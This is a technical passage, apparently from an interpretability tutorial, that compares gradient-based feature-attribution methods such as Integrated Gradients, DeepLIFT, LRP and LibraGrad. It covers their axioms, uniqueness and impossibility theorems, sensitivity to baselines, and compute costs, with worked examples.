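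Rescale also removes a jump that bias terms cause in gradient × input. For example, at $x = 9.9$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ outputs 0, and the gradient × input score is also 0. At $x = 10.1$ the output is 0.1, but gradient × input multiplies a slope of 1 by $x$ and returns 10.1. Under Rescale with a reference of $x = 0$, the ReLU's argument goes from −10 to 0.1 and its output from 0 to 0.1, so the multiplier is $0.1/10.1$ and the score is 0.1. As $x$ crosses 10, gradient × input jumps by 10, while the DeepLIFT score rises continuously from zero.

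Shrikumar and colleagues saw such jumps in a trained network. They generated random DNA sequences of 200 letters and inserted motifs, the short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. One output of the network had to detect sequences with both motifs, and two others had to detect one motif each. Gradient × input scores jumped once a stretch of DNA matched a motif closely enough, and above that point they barely differed between strong and weaker matches. A weak, accidental match could therefore score too high. IG and DeepLIFT scores rose more gradually.

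### Inputs that cancel each other

Rescale can still give zero credit to an input that affects the output. For example, a ReLU network can compute $\min(x_1, x_2)$ as $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, the ReLU's argument goes from 0 to −2 and its output stays at 0, so its multiplier is 0 and only the direct term $x_1$ contributes to the scores. Rescale gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0, the same as IG.

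The *RevealCancel rule* treats the positive and negative changes that reach a unit separately. Write $\Delta x^+$ for the sum of the positive ones, $\Delta x^-$ for the sum of the negative ones, and $x^0$ for the unit's input on the baseline. The rule asks how much the positive part changes the output $f$ when it arrives first and how much when it arrives second, and takes the average:

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^- + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\big].$$

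The formula for $\Delta y^-$ is the same with the signs swapped. Each part has its own multiplier, $\Delta y^+/\Delta x^+$ or $\Delta y^-/\Delta x^-$.

In the example, the ReLU receives $+1$ from $x_1$ and $-3$ from $x_2$. The positive part changes the ReLU's output by 1 if it is added first and by 0 if second, which averages to $\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12$. The negative part changes it by 0 if added first and by $-1$ if second, which averages to $\Delta y^- = -\tfrac12$. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from $x_1$, so $x_1$ is attributed $1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$ and $x_2$ is attributed $-(-\tfrac12) = \tfrac12$.

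Shrikumar and colleagues also use this function to argue against IG. They consider IG's score of 0 for $x_2$ misleading, because both inputs are relevant to a minimum. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same example to compare IG with the Shapley value, a method from economics that switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. The Shapley value also gives ½ to each input, and they call preferring either answer "somewhat subjective".

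IG's attribution shows which feature limited the output along the path from the baseline, in this case $x_1$ alone, while the ½ and ½ split shows which features the output needs. The split is often more useful for finding a spurious correlation. If a classifier reports a disease only when a lesion and a scanner mark are both present, and the lesion is the weaker signal, IG could give all the credit to the lesion and none to the mark.

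This happened in the DNA experiment, where IG, gradient × input and Rescale sometimes gave a clear TAL1 motif a total score of zero or less for the output that required both motifs, while RevealCancel never did. In a second experiment, Shrikumar and colleagues used the scores to choose up to 157 pixels (20% of the image) to erase from a handwritten digit so that a network would classify it as another digit, such as an 8 as a 6. RevealCancel again did better than the other methods, including Rescale. IG with 5 or 10 steps did about as well as gradient × input, which suggests that saturation was rare on this easy task. RevealCancel's inventors ran both experiments, and they used small networks.

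RevealCancel can also give scores to noise. A unit may have a threshold to filter out weak signals. Suppose its argument is −1 on the baseline and it receives changes of $+1.5$ and $-1$. The unit stays off, so Rescale gives both changes a score of zero. RevealCancel gives them $+0.25$ and $-0.25$, because the positive change alone would have switched the unit on. On the DNA network, Shrikumar and colleagues got less noise by using Rescale in the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and RevealCancel only in the layer that combines them.

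### One function, two sets of scores

Gradients keep implementation invariance because the ordinary chain rule gives the same answer whichever intermediate steps a network uses. Ratios of differences don't have this property. Sundararajan and colleagues show it with two networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

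The networks $f$ and $g$ differ only in whether they subtract 1 after or before the first ReLU. Their internal values differ only when $x_1 < 1$, and both outputs are then 0, so $f$ and $g$ are the same function. The output rises from 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$ to 1 at the input $(3,1)$.

Under Rescale, the inner ReLUs of $f$ have a multiplier of 1. The outer ReLU's argument goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is ½. The scores are $3 \times \tfrac12 = 1.5$ and $-1 \times \tfrac12 = -0.5$. For $g$, the first inner ReLU's argument goes from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is ⅔. The outer ReLU's argument and output both go from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The scores are $3 \times \tfrac23 = 2$ and −1.

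| Method | Scores for $f$ | Scores for $g$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) | 1 |
| Gradient × input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | 2 |

The disagreement comes from using only the end points. On the straight line to $(3,1)$, the argument of the outer ReLU in $g$ first falls from 0 to −⅓ and then rises to 1, so this ReLU is off for half the way. Rescale treats the argument as if it went directly from 0 to 1. Gradient × input gives consistent scores, but they add up to twice the change in the output.

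For someone debugging one fixed network, the failure is often harmless. Both sets of Rescale scores rank $x_1$ first and show $x_1$ raising the output and $x_2$ lowering it. Comparing scores between networks is riskier. Suppose an engineer retrains a classifier to make it rely less on a watermark, and the watermark's score drops from 2 to 1.5. The classifier may now rely less on the watermark, or training may have changed its implementation from $g$ to $f$ and left its behavior exactly the same. Moving a constant across a nonlinearity can change Rescale scores, but merging two consecutive linear layers doesn't, because the multipliers of linear layers are just their weights.

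Rescale can also fail within a single network, such as $f - g$, which outputs 0 for every input. Rescale gives $x_1$ a score of −0.5 and $x_2$ a score of 0.5, violating the dummy axiom, whereas IG and gradient × input both return zeros. This example is artificial, but large networks also contain parts that largely cancel. A Rescale score is therefore weaker evidence than an IG score that the output depends on a feature at all, so it's worth checking a surprising score by changing the feature and rerunning the network.

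### Layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation

DeepLIFT has an older relative, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the output score and hands it down layer by layer. Each unit passes its share, called relevance, to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them added to its weighted sum. What Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, call the simple rule is

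$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{b_j + \sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j,$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in the layer above. A common version, ε-LRP, adds a small constant to the denominator so that it can't get too close to zero. The aim is conservation, meaning that the relevance in every layer adds up to the output score. But the bias $b_j$ takes a share too, and that share never reaches the input. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$ at 10.1, $x$ gets 10.1 and the bias gets −10.

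The simple rule gives $x$ the same score as gradient × input. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) proves that this holds in general for ReLU networks. The rule divides by the activation of unit $j$, which also appears in the numerator of the preceding step, one layer nearer the output. These activations cancel at every layer, leaving the input times the product of the weights along each active path, which is gradient × input.

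But LRP is a family of rules that behave differently. Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP, like DeepLIFT, gives different scores for $f$ and $g$. The simple rule, however, gives $(3,-1)$ for both. Leaving the bias out of the denominator changes the scores to $(1.5,-0.5)$ for $f$ and $(2,-1)$ for $g$, the same as Rescale's. The criticism therefore applies to only some versions of LRP, so readers need to know which rule was used to tell whether it applies.

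Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass more crudely. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at every ReLU that is off. Guided backpropagation also discards any negative signal that arrives at a ReLU, so features that lower the output can disappear from the map. For $f$ at $(3,1)$, the signal that reaches $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ is −1, so $x_2$ scores zero. Yet raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1, with $x_1$ at 3, lowers the output from 2 to 1, so the zero score violates sensitivity. The method is therefore a poor choice for finding what counted against the correct label. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also found that randomising the weights of the upper layers barely changes the method's maps.

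### Where Rescale matches Integrated Gradients

The DeepLIFT and LRP rules look unlike gradients, but Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that both are gradients with one alteration. Wherever the chain rule calls for the derivative of a nonlinearity $f$ at $z$, substitute

$$\frac{f(z)}{z} \;\text{ for ε-LRP}, \qquad \frac{f(z) - f(\bar z)}{z - \bar z} \;\text{ for Rescale},$$

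where $\bar z$ is the value of $z$ on the baseline. Then multiply the result by the input, or by the input minus the baseline. One can implement either method by overriding the derivatives of the activation functions in a standard library, without writing new layers.

In a ReLU network without bias terms, a zero baseline makes every $\bar z$ zero, so both ratios equal the ReLU's derivative. Gradient × input, ε-LRP, Rescale and IG then all return the same scores. For activation functions that are not zero at zero, the ε-LRP ratio can be far larger than the function's slope. A sigmoid at $z = 0.01$ is about 0.5, so the ratio is about 50, although a sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP gave meaningless attributions on networks with such functions.

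Rescale's ratio is the average slope of one nonlinearity between its baseline value and its actual value, whereas IG averages the slope of the whole network along the line. Rescale therefore multiplies averages, while IG averages a product. These generally differ, so Rescale only approximates IG, and the quality of the approximation depends on the network. Ancona and colleagues compared the two methods on two handwritten-digit networks, each tested with four activation functions, two other image classifiers, and two networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They set random groups of features to zero and measured how closely the change in output followed the sum of the group's attributions, using 100 groups of each size per input and averaging over a thousand inputs.

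DeepLIFT and IG agreed closely in most of these tests, and Ancona and colleagues call DeepLIFT a good and faster approximation of IG, especially for simple models. This supports using Rescale to find the region a convolutional classifier relies on, but it's weaker support for trusting individual pixels, because the test sums attributions over groups of pixels. On Inception V3, the largest network in the study, all the gradient-based methods, including IG, were poor at predicting whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

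The exception was a network for film reviews called an LSTM. An LSTM reads a text word by word and uses gates, which multiply one signal by another to decide how much to keep. Rescale has no rule for multiplication, and if the software falls back on the ordinary derivative there, completeness fails. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

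At $(3,1)$ the output is 2, but Rescale gives 2 to each feature, a total of 4. IG gives 1⅓ and ⅔, which sum to the output. The paper advises against using Rescale for such networks.

The defect is easy to repair. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT had a rule for products in which each factor's multiplier is the average of the other factor's baseline and actual values. With this rule, each feature in the example scores 1, and the total is correct. The 2016 rule for max pooling is more doubtful. It assigns the whole change in the maximum to whichever input is largest at the end. If two inputs go from $(3,0)$ to $(1,2)$, their maximum falls from 3 to 2, and the second input gets −1 although it rose. IG gives −1.5 and +0.5. In the 2017 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues list max operations and recurrent networks as open problems.

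A quick test is to add up the scores. If the total differs clearly from the change in the output, some layer lacks a proper rule. This test would reveal the problem with the LSTM but not the one with the max-pooling rule, because that rule's scores add up correctly.

### Softmax, attention and normalisation

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image classifiers, use operations that the Linear and Rescale rules don't cover. One is softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Each output therefore depends on all the inputs, but Rescale only handles functions of one input.

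If a classifier ends in a softmax, one can avoid the problem by explaining the score before it. Shrikumar and colleagues give a second reason for doing this. Suppose the output is a sigmoid of $x_1 + x_2$ with baseline zero. At $(100, 0)$ the output rises by 0.5, and $x_1$ gets all of it. At $(100, 100)$ the output rises by the same amount, so each feature gets 0.25 and $x_1$ seems half as important as before. Its contribution to the sum is 100 in both cases. However, with the raw score, a feature that raises the scores of all labels equally gets credit even though it doesn't affect the probabilities. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a feature's average contribution over all labels from its contribution to the label in question.

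Attention uses softmax in the middle of the network, where it can't be avoided. For each word, an attention layer compares the word with the others, converts the comparisons into weights with softmax, and takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the words. Both the weights and the vectors depend on the input, so the layer multiplies one function of the input by another. LayerNorm also divides one function of the input by another, since it subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides the result by their standard deviation.

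*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) analyzes how these operations affect gradient × input. In a ReLU network, the scores of the inputs and the bias terms together add up to the output. If two such functions are multiplied, the scores add up to twice the output, as in the earlier example $x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$, where each feature scored 1. If one is divided by the other, the scores add up to zero. For $x_1/x_2$ at $(6,2)$, the output is 3 and the scores are 3 and −3. LayerNorm has nearly the same effect as division, because multiplying all its inputs by the same factor hardly changes its output. In a deep transformer, some layers inflate the signal and others cancel it, and the gradient at the input combines both errors.

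LayerNorm can cause problems for IG too. Suppose a network begins with a LayerNorm with the usual constant of $10^{-5}$ under the square root, and the baseline is zero. For an input with a standard deviation of 1, the normalised values reach 95% of their final size within the first 1% of the path from baseline to input. Fifty evenly spaced gradients miss most of that change, though the completeness check would show the error.

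LibraGrad leaves the forward pass unchanged but treats parts of the network as constants in the backward pass. These are the attention weights, the standard deviation in LayerNorm, and the gate by which smooth activation functions such as GELU multiply their input. Holding the attention weights constant means that gradients flow only through the vectors the weights average. Where a network multiplies two branches and neither is a gate or weight for the other, LibraGrad halves both gradients. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$, this gives ½ to each input, as IG does. LibraGrad still needs only one backward pass.

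Mehri and colleagues tested this on ViT-B, an image transformer, with 1,000 images from each of four datasets. They hid parts of each image in order of attribution and scored how quickly the predictions broke down, with higher scores better. Averaged over the datasets, a random order scored 26.9 and gradient × input scored 37.0. IG with 50 steps scored 36.6, so its 49 extra gradients gave no improvement over gradient × input in this test. LibraGrad's correction raised gradient × input only to 38.1, but it raised FullGrad+, which adds up gradient × input scores from every layer and every bias term, from 48.1 to 62.8.

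In Mehri and colleagues' own results on the X-ray dataset, LibraGrad lowered the score of gradient × input from 25.5 to 21.6, an exception to their claim that it improves gradient-based methods universally. Most of the benefit seems to depend on combining LibraGrad with scores from inside the network.

AttnLRP, which extends LRP to transformers, scored 40.6 in the same test. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes its efficient form as multiplying the input by a gradient, computed in one backward pass with altered derivatives at activation functions, attention and normalisation. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the activation functions in the blocks between them, where the usual rule passes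 relevance through unchanged. Researchers have since applied LRP's rules to internal components of language models, in a technique called relevance patching.

All these methods require a hand-written rule for each new kind of layer, whereas IG works on any network whose gradients a library can compute. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) proposes DynamicLRP to reduce this work. It applies LRP to the individual operations that the library records during the forward pass, so the rules are written for basic operations rather than for particular architectures.

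Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, caution that modified backward passes need careful interpretation. They prefer exact gradients because guarantees proved for them hold for the network in use. LibraGrad holds the attention weights constant, so it explains a simpler network in which those weights are fixed at their values for this input. If a word affects the output only by drawing attention away from another word, LibraGrad gives it a score of zero, which violates sensitivity. LibraGrad could therefore miss an unrelated phrase that makes a language model ignore a warning by diverting attention from it. Deleting the phrase and rerunning the model would expose the effect with one forward pass.

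## What the axioms do and do not establish

Gradient × input, Rescale and LibraGrad each break an axiom that IG satisfies, and satisfying those axioms is the reason to compute IG's extra gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues relied on axioms because they could not think of an experiment that separated a bad explanation from a bad model. One can prove that a method satisfies an axiom without running a model. But proving that a property holds for every network and every input doesn't show whether an engineer can use the scores to answer a question about one network.

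Sundararajan and colleagues originally claimed that IG is the only attribution method that satisfies all of their axioms. If so, every method that needs less compute would lack at least one desirable property.

### The uniqueness claim

IG follows the straight line from baseline to input, but one can integrate the gradient along any other route. If $\gamma(t)$ is the point reached at time $t$, feature $i$ scores

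$$A_i^{\gamma}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}\,dt,$$

which is the slope for that feature times the feature's own movement, added up along the way. Methods of this form are path methods. They are all complete, for the same reason as IG, but they divide the total differently. For $F = x_1 x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the straight line gives each feature ½. A route that raises $x_1$ first gives $x_1$ nothing, because the slope for $x_1$ is $x_2$, which is still 0. It gives $x_2$ the full 1.

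Sundararajan and colleagues first claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, and then that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Both claims are false.

The first came from economics, where Friedman had proved a similar theorem in 2004 about dividing the cost of a project among its participants. The theorem concerns monotone paths, along which no feature reverses direction. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that higher demand never lowers the total cost, so no participant's share is negative, whereas a network's output can fall as a feature rises. The network's attribution scores must therefore be allowed to be negative, which also allows non-monotone paths.

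For example, take $F = x_1 x_2$ again and a path from $(0,0)$ to $(2,0)$, then to $(2,1)$, then back to $(1,1)$. Feature 1 gains nothing on the first segment and loses 1 on the last, while feature 2 gains 2 on the second. The scores of −1 and 2 add up correctly, and the method satisfies all four axioms, but $x_1$ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output in this region. Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such paths by adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. The methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and the new axiom are the monotone path methods and averages of them, which is still a large family. It includes the Shapley value, since switching the features one at a time, in any order, follows a monotone path.

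The statement about symmetry fails because the axiom applies only to features with equal values in both the input and the baseline. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) showed that a path can be straight in those cases and curved in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a formula for such a path with a zero baseline: feature $i$ has the value $x_i t^{x_i^2}$ at time $t$, so features with equal values move together and the rest do not. For $F = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, \tfrac12)$, this path attributes 0.4 to $x_1$ and 0.1 to $x_2$, while IG attributes 0.25 to each. Both methods satisfy every axiom on the original list.

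### What the repaired theorems assume

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four versions of the uniqueness claim. Each needs an extra assumption, and some of these assumptions are more natural than others.

One version adds affine scale invariance, the axiom about units. Changing units can turn any baseline into $(0, \dots, 0)$ and any input into $(1, \dots, 1)$, provided every feature differs from its baseline. Every path must then be a stretched copy of a single path between those two points. All features have equal values at both ends of that path, so symmetry forces them to stay equal throughout, which makes the path a straight line. However, this version considers only methods that use a single monotone path. The Shapley value satisfies the same axioms but is excluded because it averages over many paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer a single path because it takes less computation, which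 is not evidence that it gives a better explanation.

Another version replaces the restriction to single paths with proportionality, which requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Take $F = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1,3)$. IG gives ¼ and ¾, as the axiom requires, while the Shapley value gives ½ to each because either feature alone brings the output to 1. If the features were the strengths of two watermarks, an engineer might well prefer ½ and ½. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models.

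A third version uses symmetric monotonicity. If the output rises at least as steeply with one feature as with another everywhere between baseline and input, the first feature must score at least as much per unit of change, even if the two features belong to different models. The last version specifies how to divide products of powers. For $x_1^{100} x_2$ with a zero baseline, $x_1$ must get 100 times the score of $x_2$ because it enters the product 100 times, whereas the Shapley value splits the output equally. A continuity condition extends the rule to all functions that a power series can approximate.

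Multiplying the gradient at the input by the difference from the baseline, $x_i - x_i'$, gives an attribution that satisfies linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality and symmetric monotonicity wherever the gradient exists. Of the axioms used in the theorems based on proportionality and symmetric monotonicity, it fails only completeness. The case for computing IG's extra gradients therefore depends heavily on how much completeness matters.

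Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best attribution method exists. They think the less common axioms indicate where IG is preferable. Sarpong and Commey argue that which of two explanations is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers.

### Complete scores can hide what happens near the input

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that any complete and linear method can fail to beat random guessing when used to infer some aspects of a model's behaviour. The result requires only a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition neural networks easily meet. It covers both IG and SHAP, a popular method based on the Shapley value.

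One feature is enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \tfrac43 x - \tfrac{10}{3}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.9).$$

The function $g$ rises to 1.2 at $x = 0.9$ and then falls, passing through 1 at the input. With one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output's net change from baseline to input, which is 1 for both functions. But raising the feature to 1.1 increases $f$ to 1.1 and lowers $g$ to 0.8.

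Someone who sees only the score must treat the two models alike. If they answer "raising the feature raises the output" with probability $p$, they are right with probability $p$ for $f$ and $1-p$ for $g$. Their average accuracy across the two models is therefore 1/2, the same as a coin toss. No other score would be more informative, because one can redraw the function between 0 and 0.9 to produce any score without changing its behaviour near 1.

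The same trick works with many features if we add up one such function per feature. Linearity lets us score each function separately, and dummy and completeness then make each feature's score equal to the change in its function from baseline to input. All methods that satisfy these axioms therefore agree on such a model. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues more generally that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

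Bilodeau and colleagues apply their result to several practical tasks. One is recourse, where a person wants to know what to change to get a different decision. If $g$ were a credit model and $x$ an applicant's income, IG would attribute +1 to income, even though earning more would hurt the application. Another task is finding spurious features. Suppose a classifier's output rises from 0 to 1 as a watermark goes from absent to half strength, then falls back to 0 at full strength. For an image with the full watermark, IG from the "absent" baseline gives the watermark 0, even though fading it to half strength would raise the output to 1.

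If IG gives a feature a non-zero score, the dummy axiom guarantees that the function depends on that feature somewhere, unless the score is a numerical error. A non-zero plain gradient guarantees the same and takes one backward pass to compute. A zero score from either method doesn't show that the function is independent of the feature.

Bilodeau and colleagues find that the plain gradient can succeed where complete methods can fail, if the question is local enough. At $x = 1$, the gradients of $f$ and $g$ are 1 and −2, so the gradient correctly distinguishes them. It is reliable only over a short distance. The gradient of $g$ suggests that lowering the feature raises the output, which holds down to 0.9, but at 0.5 the output is only 0.67. A local slope cannot predict the effect of a large edit, such as removing a watermark entirely.

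The theorem is a worst-case result: it shows that misleading pairs like $f$ and $g$ exist among the networks one could build, but not how often training produces them. A defender of IG can reply that IG was designed to divide up the difference from a baseline, and that it does so correctly in this example. That answers the charge of error, but an engineer who wants to know what a small edit would do still needs another tool. The theorem limits what one can infer from scores that are complete and linear. Sarpong and Commey instead summarise it as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is incorrect because IG meets both.

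Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question concretely and then evaluating the model directly. For example, one can test whether a watermark matters by running the network with the watermark at several strengths and comparing the outputs. Testing 20 strengths takes 20 forward passes, about as many network runs as a short IG calculation, and shows how the output changes with strength instead of giving a single number. However, someone has to suspect the watermark first. Testing each of 150,000 pixel values this way would take millions of runs, while a gradient scores all of them at once.

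### Properties missing from the list

The axioms also don't require similar inputs to get similar scores. For $F = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero baseline, IG gives $(1, 0)$ at the input $(1, 0.99)$ and $(0, 1)$ at $(0.99, 1)$. This small change in the input moves all the credit from the first feature to the second. Lundstrom and colleagues identify a common class of functions where IG can be this sensitive, and another where it can't. The plain gradient also jumps, whereas SmoothGrad changes gradually.

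Stability also has a drawback, because a stable score can fail to show which way to change an input. Suppose a model passes a water sample if its pH is at most 6 or at least 8, and a technician can change the pH by at most 1. A sample at 6.5 can pass only if the technician lowers its pH, and one at 7.5 only if the technician raises it. If a score's sign indicates the useful direction and the score changes continuously with the pH, it must be zero somewhere between these two samples. A sample at that point could also pass, but its score doesn't show which way to change the pH. No attribution method with such a score can avoid this, however much compute it uses.

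The axioms also do not ensure that a feature with a non-zero score is statistically associated with the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that IG, the plain gradient, LRP and SHAP can all give non-zero scores to suppressors, which are features that have no such association but help the model by cancelling noise in another feature. For example, a skin classifier might measure how dark a lesion looks and subtract the darkness of the healthy skin beside it to correct for poor lighting. If the two values are 5 and 2, the output is 3, and IG with a zero baseline gives the lesion a score of 5 and the healthy skin a score of −2.

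The score of −2 correctly describes the function, because the model does use the healthy skin. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that healthy skin predicts disease in the training data, and to "fix" the model by cropping the skin out. Gradient × input gives the same scores here, so IG's extra gradients don't prevent this misreading. Finding out why the model uses a feature requires looking at the data.

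### Baselines and shifted inputs

Even when the question is about a difference from a baseline, the answer can change completely with the choice of baseline. For the saturating function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at the input 2, IG gives 1 from the baseline 0. From the baseline 1, where the output has already reached its maximum, IG gives 0, the same as the gradient. IG avoids the saturation problem only if its baseline lies outside the flat region, so the extra computation can be wasted on a baseline that the network already classifies with full confidence.

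Changing the baseline can change an attribution's sign, even in a linear model. If each year of age adds 2 points, a 40-year-old's age scores +20 from a baseline of 30 and −20 from a baseline of 50. Both comparisons are correct, and the gradient is 2 in both cases. Sarpong and Commey conclude that attributions have meaning only relative to choices like the baseline, and they want studies to report those choices alongside the scores.

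*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) tests this problem on a network trained on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Kindermans and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel, so the values ran from −1 to 0, and compensated by changing each first-layer bias $b$ to $b - w^{T}m$, where $m$ is the shift added to the input. The resulting second network has the same output and gradients for the shifted digit as the first has for the original. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the explanation should therefore also stay the same, a requirement they call input invariance. In a harder version of the test, they added a checkerboard pattern instead of a uniform shift.

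| Method | Uniform shift | Checkerboard shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | unchanged | unchanged |
| Gradient × input | changes | changes |
| IG, baseline of zeros | changes | changes |
| IG, baseline of the darkest value in the data | unchanged | changes |

SmoothGrad passes or fails along with the method it averages. Kindermans and colleagues could even choose the map that gradient × input produced. They picked an input shift that made the explanation of a digit resemble a hand-drawn cat, without changing any prediction.

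IG's results after the shift depend on what image each baseline represents. A vector of zeros is a black image in the original encoding but a white one in the shifted encoding, so IG compares the digit with a white page instead of a black one, and the map changes. A baseline set to the darkest value moves from 0 to −1 with the data, so it still represents black. Under the checkerboard shift, black becomes a checkerboard, which no uniform baseline can match.

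Shifting the baseline by the same amount as the input leaves IG's scores unchanged, because the differences $x_i - x_i'$ and the gradients along the path stay the same. Affine scale invariance already requires converting the baseline in this way. The failure therefore comes from a fixed rule for choosing the baseline, such as "use zeros". Multiplying the gradient by $x_i - x_i'$ also avoids the failure if the baseline shifts with the input. The plain gradient passes the test because it doesn't use a baseline, but a method that returned the same map for every input would pass too. The test still matters in practice, because an engineer who changes how a data pipeline normalises images but leaves the baseline at zeros can get a new heat map from a model whose behaviour hasn't changed.

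### Changing coordinates

Another argument for IG concerns a network's internal activations. Input features such as pixels or incomes are natural things to score, but a layer's activations form a vector that can be described with many sets of axes. Researchers often choose new axes because they seem easier to interpret. A sensible method should give consistent results when the axes change. In particular, if the activation differs from its baseline along only one axis, that axis should get all the credit.

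Suppose the baseline is $(0,0)$, the activation is $(1,0)$, and the rest of the network computes $F = z_1 z_2$, which is 0 at both points. IG gives both coordinates a score of 0. A path that detours through $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ gives $z_1$ a score of ¼ and $z_2$ a score of −¼, even though $z_2$ is 0 at both endpoints. This detour may look reasonable in the coordinates $x_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $x_2 = z_1 - z_2$, where it raises $x_1$ from 0 to 1 and then does the same for $x_2$.

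Among monotone paths and averages of them, only the straight line gives zero attribution to every direction in which the input and baseline don't differ, for all functions and all choices of axes. This property is a better reason to use a straight line than simplicity, and it also rules out the Shapley value. But it isn't a reason to prefer IG to methods that need one backward pass. The gradient times $x_i - x_i'$ also has this property, and so does Rescale, because a change of axes is a linear layer and Rescale treats linear layers exactly.

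Researchers also can't use consistency to choose the axes. They can always point the first axis from the baseline to the activation, and IG then attributes the entire change in output to that axis. This result is consistent with the scores on any other axes, but it doesn't show which parts of the layer matter.

### What completeness offers a debugger

Completeness allows a numerical check for bugs, because the scores must add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. The plain gradient and gradient × input have no required total, so a bug in the code that computes them can go unnoticed. The check can't detect an unsuitable baseline, though, because completeness holds for any baseline.

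Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness most useful when the numeric value of the output matters, and give the example of a model that sets insurance premiums from credit features. If a customer's premium is 300 dollars above that of a baseline customer, IG can attribute 240 dollars to missed payments and 60 to everything else. An engineer can also add up the attributions of pixels in a region, or of the pieces of a word, without losing part of the total.

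These sums do not always equal the effect of removing the features. For $F = x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, each feature gets half the output, yet resetting either one to 0 removes all of it. A feature's score equals the effect of resetting it if the model is a sum of one-feature functions. To find out what removing a feature would do in other models, one has to remove it and rerun the network.

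An engineer who needs only completeness can get it from Rescale with one backward pass, provided every layer has a proper rule.

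## What each method costs to run

The number of passes through the network measures a method's compute regardless of hardware. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* gives a formula for each method in the library. With the usual settings, one explanation needs the following number of passes.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 1 |
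| DeepLIFT | 2 (input and baseline) | 1 (modified) |
| SmoothGrad | about 50 | about 50 |
| IG | 20 to 300 | 20 to 300 |
| IG on a translation model | 100 to 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |

Both ranges for IG come from Sundararajan and colleagues, who needed the larger one for an LSTM translation system because it was highly nonlinear.

SmoothGrad needs two passes for each noisy copy, and the extra computation makes the map smoother. With 50 copies, it takes as much computation as IG with 50 steps and two and a half times as much as IG with 20. Myana and colleagues left SmoothGrad out of a timing comparison of path methods, calling it extremely slow because it needs a separate attribution for every copy. That is a little unfair when each attribution is a single gradient, since IG also computes a separate gradient for each step.

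In training, a backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass because it computes derivatives for the weights as well as the activations. Attribution needs only the derivatives for the activations, so its backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as its forward pass. If each pass counts as one unit of work, DeepLIFT takes three units and the gradient takes two.

### How many steps are enough

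IG's numerical error depends on where and how often the software samples the gradient. Both effects appear with the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which has an exact score of 1 for baseline 0 and input 2.

| Steps | Sampling at the end of each interval | Sampling at midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
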